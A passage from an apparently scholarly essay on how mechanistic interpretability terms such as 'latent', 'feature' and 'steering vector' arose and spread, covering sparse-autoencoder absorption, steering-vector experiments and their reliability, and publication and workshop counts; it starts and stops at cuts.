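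They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they had trained on two other models. Larger and sparser autoencoders had more of it. Their figures are probably too low, because they counted only cases where the main latents were completely inactive and one other latent dominated. Their method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, by which point the model has copied the letter to a later token. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later measure that avoids this problem by calculating how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction.

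The experiment separates the three things Smith wanted to distinguish. The word's spelling is an attribute of the input, the probe's direction is an estimate of how the model represents that spelling, and the latent belongs to the autoencoder. On "short", the first letter is S and the model represents this, but the S latent is inactive. If all three were called "features", a researcher would have to say that the S feature fails to fire on a word that has the S feature. The abstract of the paper's 2025 version comes close to this when it describes features that fail to fire and get absorbed into their "children features".

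Absorption partly explains why latents often miss cases of the concept they seem to detect. First letters are unusually easy to study because every word has a correct answer. Chanin and colleagues worry about people using latents to monitor a model for bias or deception. Nobody has a complete list of deceptive sentences, so a gap like the one at "short" would be much harder to notice.

### Incomplete and divisible sets of latents

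In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (ICLR 2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues examined whole sets of latents. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find such a set.

To test completeness, they compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had added information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it got worse, the stitched autoencoder represented the same information twice, and they could instead swap the latent in for its counterparts in the smaller autoencoder. They couldn't test every combination, so they sorted the latents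 by how closely their directions matched, using a cutoff chosen from early experiments.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smaller one, which had 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". On text that activated it, the smaller autoencoder's error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other text. The larger autoencoder's error rose only half as much. The smaller one had therefore missed some information, rather than just describing it more coarsely.

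Making the autoencoder larger creates a different problem, because a single latent may then represent a combination of features. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might learn nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution, even though the network has only six features.

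They tested whether real latents are combinations of this kind by training a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 latents from GPT-2. It learned 2,304 "meta-latents" and used about four of them to rebuild each original direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E, among others. In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and had to pick the right latent out of five. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of small autoencoders trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

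The evidence that small autoencoders miss things is strong, since adding latents measurably improves them. The evidence that latents aren't atomic is less direct. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so its descriptions are quite incomplete, and GPT-2 may not treat a vector as a sum just because it can be written as one. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that each latent is one indivisible feature. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

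### How far the new word spread

The glossary in Leask's paper defines a latent as "a learned feature of the SAE rather than a feature of the data", so it explains the new word with the old one. Other papers from 2025 and 2026 also mix the two words.

Some arguments depend on having two words. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied "dense" latents, meaning those that are active very often. When they removed the part of the activation space that these latents cover and trained new autoencoders, few dense latents appeared. They concluded that the frequent activity is a real property of the language model, although it looks like a failure of the sparsity penalty. The paper's title would be a tautology in the older vocabulary, which called latents "features" too. Yet the abstract also calls the latents "dense features".

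*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls the units of its circuits "latents". It follows earlier work in calling the resulting circuits "feature circuits", because people commonly interpret latents as features that the model uses. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) distinguishes features from latents when it describes a punctuation feature that fragments into latents for commas, periods and question marks, but elsewhere it refers to an autoencoder's "learned features".

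Other authors have kept "feature". *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies the word to the encoder's activations, but its title is the question that Smith feared the word would hide. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes "candidate feature directions", where the adjective can serve much the same purpose as a new noun, and warns against treating an autoencoder's directions as the one true set.

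The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a feature as a geometric structure in a model's activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on the model's behaviour related to that concept. Under this definition, a feature can be a curved surface as well as a single direction, and an autoencoder unit counts as a feature only if it passes a causal test. But one of the review's sections is headed "Dead Features", the usual name for units that never activate, and such units can't meet the definition.

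In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) begin by defining a latent as a learned component of an autoencoder and a feature as a property of the model that the component may capture. They then ask how to tell whether latents from two autoencoders capture the same feature. A researcher might compare the directions that the latents add, the inputs that activate them, or their effects on the model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the first two comparisons can disagree completely. For example, a latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a small l could add the same direction but never be active together.

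In practice the disagreement may be milder. Leask and colleagues found that when latents from two GPT-2 autoencoders had fairly similar directions, the similarity of their directions closely tracked that of their activations. But researchers have found that autoencoders trained the same way on the same model can learn different latents. The number of features two autoencoders share depends partly on how the researcher compares them.

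## Steering vector: an academic term that spread through a forum

A steering vector is a tool, unlike a feature or a latent. Calling something a steering vector implies that adding it to a model's activations will change the output as the user intends. Researchers can test this without settling what a feature is.

### One vector for each sentence

The paper by Subramani and colleagues appeared in 2022 in the *Findings* of the ACL, a companion publication to the main conference. They wanted to know whether a language model already contains the information needed to produce a particular sentence. They took the smallest version of GPT-2, kept its weights fixed, and began with a random vector *z* for each target sentence. They then adjusted *z* in small steps, as one would adjust weights in training, to find

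ẑ = argmax_z Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

Here *xₜ* is the sentence's *t*-th token, and *p* is the probability the model gives that token, based on the tokens before it, when *z* is added to the activations. Suppose the tokens of a three-token sentence have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, so their logarithms add up to −1.02. If a better *z* raises all three probabilities to 0.99, the sum rises to −0.03, and the model will almost certainly produce the sentence.

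The researchers tried this on 256 sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia. When they added the vector at layer 6 of 12, the model reproduced the sentences perfectly, scoring 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Adding it only at the first token still gave 99.8. The method failed at the two ends of the network, scoring 34 where tokens enter and 7 just before the output.

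For 63 of 64 sentences from books, eight random starting points led to eight different vectors that each reproduced the sentence exactly. The eight vectors for a sentence lay close together, and their average worked almost as well.

A steering vector in this sense encodes one sentence and can't make other text more cheerful or more formal. The later meaning is closer to another vector in the same paper, which Subramani and colleagues called an offset vector. To make it, they averaged the steering vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews, did the same for 100 negative ones, and subtracted one average from the other. They then added a multiple of the difference to the steering vector of a new sentence. With a multiplier of 1, "the desserts were very bland" stayed the same, and with 1.5 it became "the desserts were very tasty". In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" became a string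 of repetitions about bitter taste with a multiplier of 1.5, and "the taste is unpleasant" with 2. The method did about as well as earlier systems designed for the task, though not as well as the best ones.

People had steered generated images in much the same way for years. In 2016 Tom White described a "smile vector" that added a smile to a generated face. Researchers had also done arithmetic with word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". For language models, the closest precedent was a method called Plug and Play Language Models, which used a separate classifier to adjust the model's activations as it generated text.

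### The forum post of May 2023

In May 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues published a post on the Alignment Forum about steering GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2. They had already tried steering a small network trained to find cheese in a maze. When they subtracted a "cheese vector" from its activations, the network behaved as if the cheese weren't there.

Their introductory example for GPT-2-XL makes it talk about weddings:

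1. They give the model the prompt " wedding". The software puts a start marker in front, so the prompt has two positions.
2. They record the residual stream at both positions just before layer 6. Each position really holds 1,600 numbers, but the post pretends there is only one. The recorded values are −10 and 36.
3. They start a new run on "I love dogs", which has four positions including the marker, and stop before layer 6.
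4. They add −10 at the marker and 36 at "I", and let the model finish as usual.

The values −10 and 36 are the steering vector. With a coefficient of 2, the added values would be −20 and 72. Nothing is added at "love" and "dogs", but attention heads in later layers can carry the change to those positions.

The team found that pairs of opposite prompts worked better. They ran "Love" and "Hate" separately, subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and multiplied the result by 5. Both runs begin with the same marker, so the difference at that position is always zero. "Hate" is two tokens in GPT-2 and "Love" is one, so they added a space after "Love" to make the lengths match. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the normal model continued with "you're a coward" and the steered one with "you're a wonderful person". The team disclosed that they had picked their opening example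 from 30 attempts and most of the others from three.

In 2022, "steering vector" meant a single vector that encoded a sentence and took many steps of optimization to find. In the post, the term referred to a short series of vectors, one for each position, computed from two runs of the model and intended to change the topic or tone of whatever the model wrote next.

Turner and his colleagues described the 2022 paper as the most closely related work. As for their method, they claimed only to be the first to steer a language model by adding vectors found without optimization. They also cited Nanda's experiment on the Othello network, a method for editing facts in another language model, and the research on images and word vectors. Some readers still thought they had neglected related work. Turner and his colleagues did claim to have coined the phrase "activation engineering" for any technique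 that steers a model by modifying its activations.

The post included measurements as well as examples. A "weddings" vector improved the model's predictions for sentences about weddings and left those for unrelated sentences about as good as before. Random vectors similar in size to a steering vector had little effect on the text. The team searched for an hour without finding a vector that made the model speak French, and they couldn't get it to follow the word "goose" with a special phrase. They also didn't know why one wedding vector wrecked the output at a coefficient of 100 while an anger vector left it coherent at 2,000.

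Readers reported their own tests in the comments. One compared outputs from "Love" alone with outputs from "Love" minus "Hate" without knowing which was which. He judged "Love" alone more loving in 15 trials and "Love" minus "Hate" more loving in 12, so subtracting the opposite seemed to make little difference in his set-up. Another reader got GPT-2 small to switch to something resembling French by adding up vectors from many half-translated sentences, although the French made no sense.

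In the main text of the post, the team called the results strong evidence that the model represents features as directions. But they wrote in a footnote that GPT-2-XL might not have a wedding direction at all, and that they had observed only that adding certain vectors produced text that seemed to be more about weddings.

### The name that Turner dropped

The technique was originally called "algebraic value editing". One reader thought the post was the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen, but objected that the name was pretentious because it suggested that the researchers were editing the model's values, when nobody knew what those were. Turner replied that he had phased the name out for that reason. The name remained in the code repository and in some prediction markets, where people had bet on how well the technique would work.

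"Steering vector" implies less than the old name, since one can steer a model without knowing anything about its values. But the post still included speculation that adding vectors might change which goals a model pursues, along with the caveat that the effects might be only superficial changes of style.

Another commenter reported that a DeepMind reading group had been discussing the work and was confused about why it wasn't on arXiv, the server where most machine-learning researchers post their papers. One of the authors replied that an arXiv version was coming and that they were also preparing a conference paper. Researchers at DeepMind were therefore reading about steering vectors on a forum before there was a paper to cite.

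The paper was first called *Activation Addition: Steering Language Models Without Optimization* and later became *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. The later version credits Subramani for the term "steering vector" and compares the method with alternatives, which the post had hardly done. On one standard set of prompts, the "Love" minus "Hate" vector reduced toxic language by 20%, compared with 29% for the best alternative. On text from the message board /pol/, the vector reduced it by 6%, compared with 37%, and the steered text was much less fluent. Steering was better than a simple prompt at turning positive film reviews negative, succeeding 40% of the time compared with 27%, but it again made the text less fluent. Turner and his co-authors concluded that the method needed few resources and was sometimes effective, but was not the best available.

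### Averages over many pairs, and rival names

A single pair of prompts differs in many ways besides the intended one. "Love" and "Hate" don't even have the same number of tokens. Contrastive activation addition, which Nina Panickssery (cited in some papers as Rimsky) and colleagues presented at ACL in 2024, reduces this problem by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, explains the calculation:

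s = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Each *xᵢ* is a question with two answers. The answer *yᵢ⁺* shows the target behaviour and *yᵢ⁻* does not. The activation vector at the answer token in one layer is *a*. For example, one question testing a preference for quick rewards offers a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. The researcher runs the model once with each answer filled in, subtracts the activations, and averages the differences over all *N* questions. To steer, they add λs to the activations at every position after the user's prompt, where λ sets the strength. A negative λ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

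Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in two versions of Llama 2. Steering had meaningful effects in both multiple-choice tests and ratings by GPT-4, though their size varied between behaviours. Steering too strongly damaged the text. As in 2022, each steering vector was a single vector, but it now represented a behaviour. Most later studies of reliability use this kind of vector.

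The names for the field multiplied at the same time. "Representation engineering" comes from a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. They chose this name over "activation engineering" and "activation steering" because some methods change a model's weights. They admit that the line between changing activations and changing weights is blurry. For example, adding a fixed vector to the output of an MLP layer is the same as changing that layer's bias. Braun treats activation engineering and representation engineering as two names for one field. Some people who work with open models call a steering vector a "control vector". "Activation steering" remains common in paper titles, such as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation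 Steering* (2026).

The choice between "activation" and "representation" matters because "representation" implies that the numbers a model computes, its activations, stand for something. Wehner and colleagues state that representation engineering assumes models represent the concepts that people want to control. The term "activation addition" describes the same arithmetic without this assumption.

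### Steering compared with prompting

The obvious alternative to a steering vector is to ask the model for what one wants. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two using 500 concepts from the descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. The training data for each concept consisted of 72 responses that expressed it, written by a language model, and 72 that didn't. They then tried to make Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters include the concept in their answers to ordinary instructions.

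Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any of them lowered it sharply. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 ÷ (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, as when a model asked for a recipe rambles about the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

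For each steering method, the researchers tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and used the best strength on the other half. The table gives average scores for most of the methods.

| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a finetuning method that edits activations | 0.741 |
| Finetuning all weights (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
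| LoRA, which finetunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 |
| Direction of a sparse autoencoder latent | 0.165 |
| Vector optimized to produce the example responses | 0.026 |

The difference between averages is the closest of these to contrastive activation addition, and it scored about a quarter as high as prompting. The optimized vector, which resembles the 2022 method but has to work for a concept instead of one sentence, almost always failed. Prompting gained far more from the larger model than steering did. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came close to prompting in the 2-billion-parameter model but fell well behind in the larger one.

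The same directions were much better at detecting concepts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the difference between averages scored 0.942, slightly above prompting at 0.929. Latents chosen by their descriptions scored 0.695. When the researchers chose the latents that best detected each concept, detection rose to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. Evidently, a direction can detect a concept well without being good for steering a model toward it.

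Wu and colleagues caution that the automatic descriptions of latents often concern single tokens and miss more abstract ideas, which partly explains the latents' poor results. Their ranking also conflicts with the survey by Wehner and colleagues, who found that representation engineering tends to control behaviour better than prompting or finetuning. The survey collected comparisons from many papers with different tasks and prompts, whereas AxBench tested every method on the same concepts with the same judge. AxBench is therefore the better guide to how the methods rank, at least for adding a concept to a small model's answers.

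Yang, Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a broader test, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026). They evaluated 23 methods, including newer ones that adjust the strength from token to token, on the same two Gemma models. They measured how strongly each method expressed a concept and what else it changed, such as fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of these had greater side effects overall. Side effects generally grew with the strength of steering and tended to get worse when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, although the concept often still came through. A practical advantage of steering over prompting is that a user can adjust its strength continuously.

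### When steering vectors fail

A steering vector that works on average can still fail on many inputs. In a 2024 NeurIPS paper, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that contrastive vectors made the target answer less likely for a substantial share of inputs. The same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in two different models, so the difficulty seemed to come mainly from the behaviour or its dataset.

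Braun studied this on 36 of the same multiple-choice datasets with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 others to test it. Steering worked on average, but it moved about a third of all answers in the wrong direction. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

He found that a vector was more reliable when it was the average of differences that pointed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs of answers give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average, (3, 0), is nearly as long as each of them and points in nearly the same direction. If the differences are instead (1, 3) and (1, −3), they are just as long, but their average is only (1, 0), because the 3 and −3 cancel out. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average in the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest.

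Better prompts didn't solve the problem. Braun built vectors in seven ways, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour could have cosine similarities as low as 0.07, meaning they pointed in very different directions. No method was clearly better than the others, and they tended to work poorly on the same datasets. He concluded that some behaviours don't correspond to any single direction. That would explain these results, though his experiments don't rule out other explanations.

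In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the analysis to six newer models and 38 datasets. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups of activations. This ratio is high when the groups are far apart and tightly clustered, and its correlation with the effect of steering was 0.76. They also created artificial activations with a known true direction for a feature. In these, the ratio depended mostly on how close the steering vector was to that direction (a correlation of 0.91), and much less on how many other features were active. Poor steering may therefore often mean that averaging has found the wrong direction, even if a right one exists. They tested only multiple-choice answers, and they note that correlation doesn't establish cause.

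A concept can also be present in the activations but impossible to steer with a vector. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) covers 24 families of concepts. Steering towards a continent raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.77 in a Llama model, while steering for parity (whether a number is odd or even) typically changed it by less than 0.01. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, several kinds of factual information could be read from the activations, but not in a form that lined up with the model's output, and steering had no effect.

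Some reported failures of steering may come from testing at one fixed layer or strength. Braun added his vectors at layer 13, and Yang and colleagues applied most of their single-layer methods at layer 20. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), the best layer depends heavily on the concept, so a test at one layer can make steering look unreliable when it would work well at another. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which one fixed strength was too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. It also uses the model's internal activations to try to predict, before the model finishes its answer, whether steering will succeed. With enough searching, a user can probably find a vector, layer and strength that work for many concepts, but having to search removes some of the simplicity that made the method attractive in 2023.

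Even a vector that works doesn't reveal how the model represents the concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. If the later layers respond approximately linearly to small changes, they may ignore some directions, and adding anything along those directions doesn't change the output. For example, if the later layers respond only to the first of two neurons, the vectors (3, 0) and (3, 7) steer the model identically, although they point in very different directions. No experiment on the output could show which of them, if either, is the direction the model uses to represent weddings.

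## How the terms reached conference papers, and how far they spread

Researchers at DeepMind were discussing the 2023 post on steering vectors before there was a paper to cite. Other terms also reached conferences indirectly, through chat groups, forum posts, mentoring programmes and software. Each route has at least one documented case, although it is easier to establish where people met than which words they learned there.

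### Chat groups and forum posts

The oldest documented group is the #circuits channel on Distill's Slack. Olah and colleagues described the circuits project as an open scientific collaboration hosted there. In the acknowledgements of "Zoom In", they thanked three people from the channel by name for detailed feedback. One of them, Stefan Sietzen, had also developed many of the ideas further, and Olah's team expected his work to appear in later articles in the thread. A reader could therefore start by commenting in the chat and later contribute research.

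Saphra and Wiegreffe list a Discord reading group and a Slack workspace for open-source research among the places where researchers shared results before mid-2023. Some people concerned about the risks of AI did not want to publish formally, arguing that papers on interpretability would speed up the development of dangerous systems, while others wanted more contact with universities. Chat groups were still in use in June 2026, when the organisers of *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4*, a weekend research contest, told participants to join a chat server to find teammates.

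Lee Sharkey's work is a clear example of the move from a forum to a conference. In 2022 he, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report, "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders", on the Alignment Forum. Sharkey was the last author of the study of Pythia models by Cunningham and colleagues, which appeared at ICLR in 2024. In 2025 he was the first author of a long review in a peer-reviewed journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several universities and small organisations.

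Researchers who made this move mostly chose general machine-learning conferences or set up new workshops. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that ACL and its interpretability workshop, BlackboxNLP, struggled to attract them. One reason was ACL's policy on preprints (papers posted online before review), which has since changed. ACL papers from those years are therefore a poor guide to how widely people used the terms elsewhere.

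### Mentoring and software

Since 2021 the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) has been a common way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning. MATS's *AI Interpretability* lists Neel Nanda, who had worked on transformer circuits at Anthropic, as a mentor, so newcomers could learn the vocabulary from someone who had helped to establish it. MATS reports that a participant in its summer 2024 programme co-founded Decode Research, an AI safety organisation. The review by Sharkey and colleagues lists both MATS and Decode Research among its affiliations.

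The organisers of the ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) credited much of the field's rapid growth to introductory guides, coding tutorials and easy-to-use software. Their examples included TransformerLens, a library by Nanda and Joseph Bloom for examining language models, and they planned a hands-on session with it. Nanda was an organiser, so he was partly judging his own work. Their claim was about how people joined the field, and nobody has measured how much the software affected their vocabulary.

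Some software has the terms in its name. *Circuit Insights* (2025) cites the library circuit-tracer, whose developers describe it as a tool for "finding feature circuits". Its users see both words even if they haven't read "Zoom In".

These routes also overlapped because the same people were active in several of them, so it is hard to say how much any single route contributed. Nanda, for example, co-wrote the 2021 framework for transformer circuits, compiled a glossary, mentored newcomers, wrote software and helped to run the workshop.

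### Web essays as founding references

Authors who use a technical term usually cite whoever defined it, and several of these terms were defined on websites. When the organisers of the 2024 workshop explained what a circuit was, they cited two web publications, the Circuits thread and the 2021 framework. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) lists 11 milestones in mechanistic interpretability, at least three of which first appeared as web essays: "Zoom In", the 2021 framework and "Toy Models of Superposition".

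Tutorials and guides reinforced this habit. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular ones often start their reading on language models with work from 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who relied on one would have had little reason to look for earlier academic work, and would naturally have treated the essays as the beginning of the field.

The essays were also easy to cite in the same way as papers. Distill gave "Zoom In" a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals use, and printed a ready-made reference naming itself as the journal. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) cites the essay with that DOI. Its bibliography also lists a LessWrong post from 2020, Sharkey's forum post, "Scaling Monosemanticity" and several conference papers.

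Papers cite web publications that had received very different amounts of checking. Outside researchers had reproduced some results of "Toy Models", while forum posts had only the comments of readers who happened to respond. It is unclear whether reviewers had to approve "Zoom In". Reference lists seldom show these differences. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite "Toy Models" by its arXiv number but label "Towards Monosemanticity" a blog post. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) cites a 2025 Anthropic paper with "Transformer Circuits" in place of a journal name. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites Sharkey's post as "AI Alignment Forum, volume 6, pages 12–13", although the forum has neither volumes nor pages. An automatic citation tool probably caused the error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) more helpfully marks one preprint in its bibliography as the work of a single author and not peer reviewed.

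A paper can also credit a term to an essay that was not the first to use it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says that Elhage and colleagues "dubbed" the mixed responses of neurons polysemanticity in 2022, but Olah and colleagues had already used the term in "Zoom In".

### A two-year delay

Some of Anthropic's web papers took much longer than others to reach arXiv. "Toy Models" reached arXiv in September 2022, the month it came out. Templeton and colleagues published "Scaling Monosemanticity" on Anthropic's site on 21 May 2024, but it did not appear on arXiv until May 2026.

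In the meantime, researchers read, criticized and cited the web version. GreaterWrong's list of forum posts, *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, includes a set of comments on the paper from 3 June 2024, 13 days after its release. "Polysemanticity or Polysemy?" cited the web address in April 2026, a month before the arXiv version appeared.

The title page of the arXiv version still has the 2024 date, along with a link to the original. The introduction still describes the team's autumn 2023 results as from "eight months ago", although they were more than two and a half years old when the paper was posted to arXiv. The site's moderators screen submissions but do not referee them, so posting the paper did not amount to peer review. Posting gave it a standard identifier and made it easier for databases to find. A database that goes by posting date would now count it as a 2026 paper, two years after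 it had its main influence.

### Workshops

Workshops let people present research at a major conference without publishing a full conference paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the field's earlier meetings as invitation-only, but the 2024 workshop at ICML had an open call for papers. One of its organisers advertised it on the Alignment Forum in *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), encouraging readers to submit projects, including software and negative results. Forum writers could therefore get double-blind academic review without writing more than four pages.

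The call used the field's vocabulary, listing "decoding superposition" as a suggested topic, but it also invited papers on whether circuits and features are the right way to think about models. The paper by Shi and colleagues, which tested whether published circuits should count as circuits, won third prize.

| Workshop | Submissions | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024, Vienna | 143 | 93 accepted papers |
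| NeurIPS 2025 | 320 | Over 600 attendees |
| ICML 2026, Seoul | 801 | 59 rejections before review; about 200 places for posters in the room |

The attendance figure comes from *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 meeting. The submission figures come from *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* by Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), who chaired the 2026 programme.

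Submissions grew 5.6-fold in two years, but the number of people doing serious work in the field probably grew more slowly. Arditi and colleagues found that single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions to 24%, or from roughly 13 papers to roughly 200. Without them, submissions still grew more than fourfold, from about 130 to 600. The share of submissions whose first author was also first author of another submission rose from 6% to 19%.

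Arditi and colleagues also ran every paper through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text is AI-written. Papers by single authors, and by people who had submitted several, tended to contain more AI-written text than the rest. Papers that appeared to be mostly AI-written were also much less likely to be accepted. Arditi and colleagues did not try to separate the effect of AI tools from the ordinary growth of the field, and most major AI conferences were growing quickly too.

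Researchers have also brought the name back to the study of images, where the circuits work began. In 2025, Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues ran a workshop called *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference.

### Counts of the field's name

Two studies have counted publications on mechanistic interpretability. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 80,814 papers that ACL, CVPR, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted for their main programmes between 2017 and 2025. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched academic databases in spring 2025. The database figures below come from Web of Science.

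| Year | Papers at the five conferences | Share of all papers at those conferences | Publications in Web of Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Not given | Not given | 3 |
| 2023 | 13 | 0.11% | 9 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0.19% | 23 |
| 2025 | 100 | 0.51% | Not given |

The number of conference papers on mechanistic interpretability rose 3.7-fold in 2025. The conferences also accepted 38% more papers that year, so the field's share of accepted papers grew about 2.7-fold. The field was still small compared with large language models, a label Khanbayov and Kurban gave to about 1,296 papers in 2025. The 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability came from only three of the five conferences.

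Khanbayov and Kurban assigned topics with a program called KeyBERT, which works mainly from a paper's title and any author-supplied keywords. It converts the text and each phrase that might describe it into vectors, then picks the phrases whose vectors point in a similar direction to the text's. The researchers then merged different forms of the same name, such as "LLM" and "large language model". This method can miss a paper about circuits or sparse autoencoders if its title and keywords don't mention mechanistic interpretability.

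Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched for the name itself and describe two problems with this method. The first, which they call exclusion, is that the search misses researchers who do this kind of work under another name, and everything on blogs and forums, which the databases don't cover. The second, broadness, is that the search also returns unrelated work, because "mechanistic" has older uses in biology, physics and engineering. Most of the results in PubMed, a medical database, had nothing to do with interpreting neural networks. One paper, for example, combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of a brain tumour.

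Their own figures also need some caution. They report 23 publications for 2024 in two places, once for "mechanistic interpretability" alone and once for that phrase combined with "machine learning", so it is unclear which search produced the number. Databases also add publications with some delay, so a later search might find more for 2024.

The two counts for 2023 and 2024 are similar but don't necessarily cover the same papers. One covers five conferences and uses a program to assign topics, while the other is based on a search for an exact phrase in journals and a selection of conferences. Both leave out many papers. The ICML workshop alone accepted 93 papers in 2024, more than three times as many as Khanbayov and Kurban found in the main programmes of all five conferences that year. The workshop has no formal proceedings, so authors can publish the same work elsewhere. The call for the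 third meeting, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), invited papers that the main conference had already accepted, so adding the workshop and conference figures together would count some papers twice.

Khanbayov and Kurban think the field could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. They base this on an early-warning method that looks for recent topics growing fast at several conferences. When they tested the method on older data, only 19 of the 71 topics it picked out went on to grow at least threefold, so the forecast is quite uncertain.

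### How to count the terms themselves

Both studies counted the field's name, which people now use for many kinds of research. A paper can use that name without any of the six terms, or several of the terms without the name. Nobody seems to have published a count of the terms in arXiv, ICLR or ACL papers.

Individual titles at least show how far some terms have spread. "Signal in the Noise" cites a six-page paper from CVPR 2024 about turning polysemantic neurons into "pure features" by identifying circuits. The CVPR paper's title contains four words from the 2020 glossary, including "pure", which most researchers had by then replaced with "monosemantic". NeurIPS lists a 2024 workshop poster on the limitations of steering vectors. In 2025 the Conference on Language Modeling had a paper on how polysemanticity emerges, and in 2026 *Nature Machine Intelligence* published an article on "neural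 superposition". Some of the vocabulary has also reached ACL's publications. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Findings* of the ACL-affiliated conference EMNLP, refers to separating a model's "superimposed features".

Khanbayov and Kurban, who study publication trends rather than neural networks, describe the field as a search for "circuits, features, and information-flow pathways". So some people outside interpretability use these terms, but a handful of examples isn't enough to tell how common they are.

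A simple text search would not settle this, because all six terms have other uses.

| Term | Other uses that a search would find |
|---|---|
| Feature | An input variable, or any quantity that a network learns to calculate |
| Circuit | Electronic, quantum and logic circuits; connected groups of neurons in a brain |
| Superposition | Quantum states; sums of waves or signals |
| Polysemantic, monosemantic | Words with several meanings or one |
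| Steering vector | In antenna arrays, a description of how a signal from a given direction reaches each antenna |

The different senses can occur in the same paper. "Polysemanticity or Polysemy?" cites a 2025 ICLR paper that uses words that are polysemous in the ordinary linguistic sense to evaluate sparse autoencoders. A search for words beginning with "polysem" could not show whether such a paper was about neurons, words or both.

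A useful count would need four steps:

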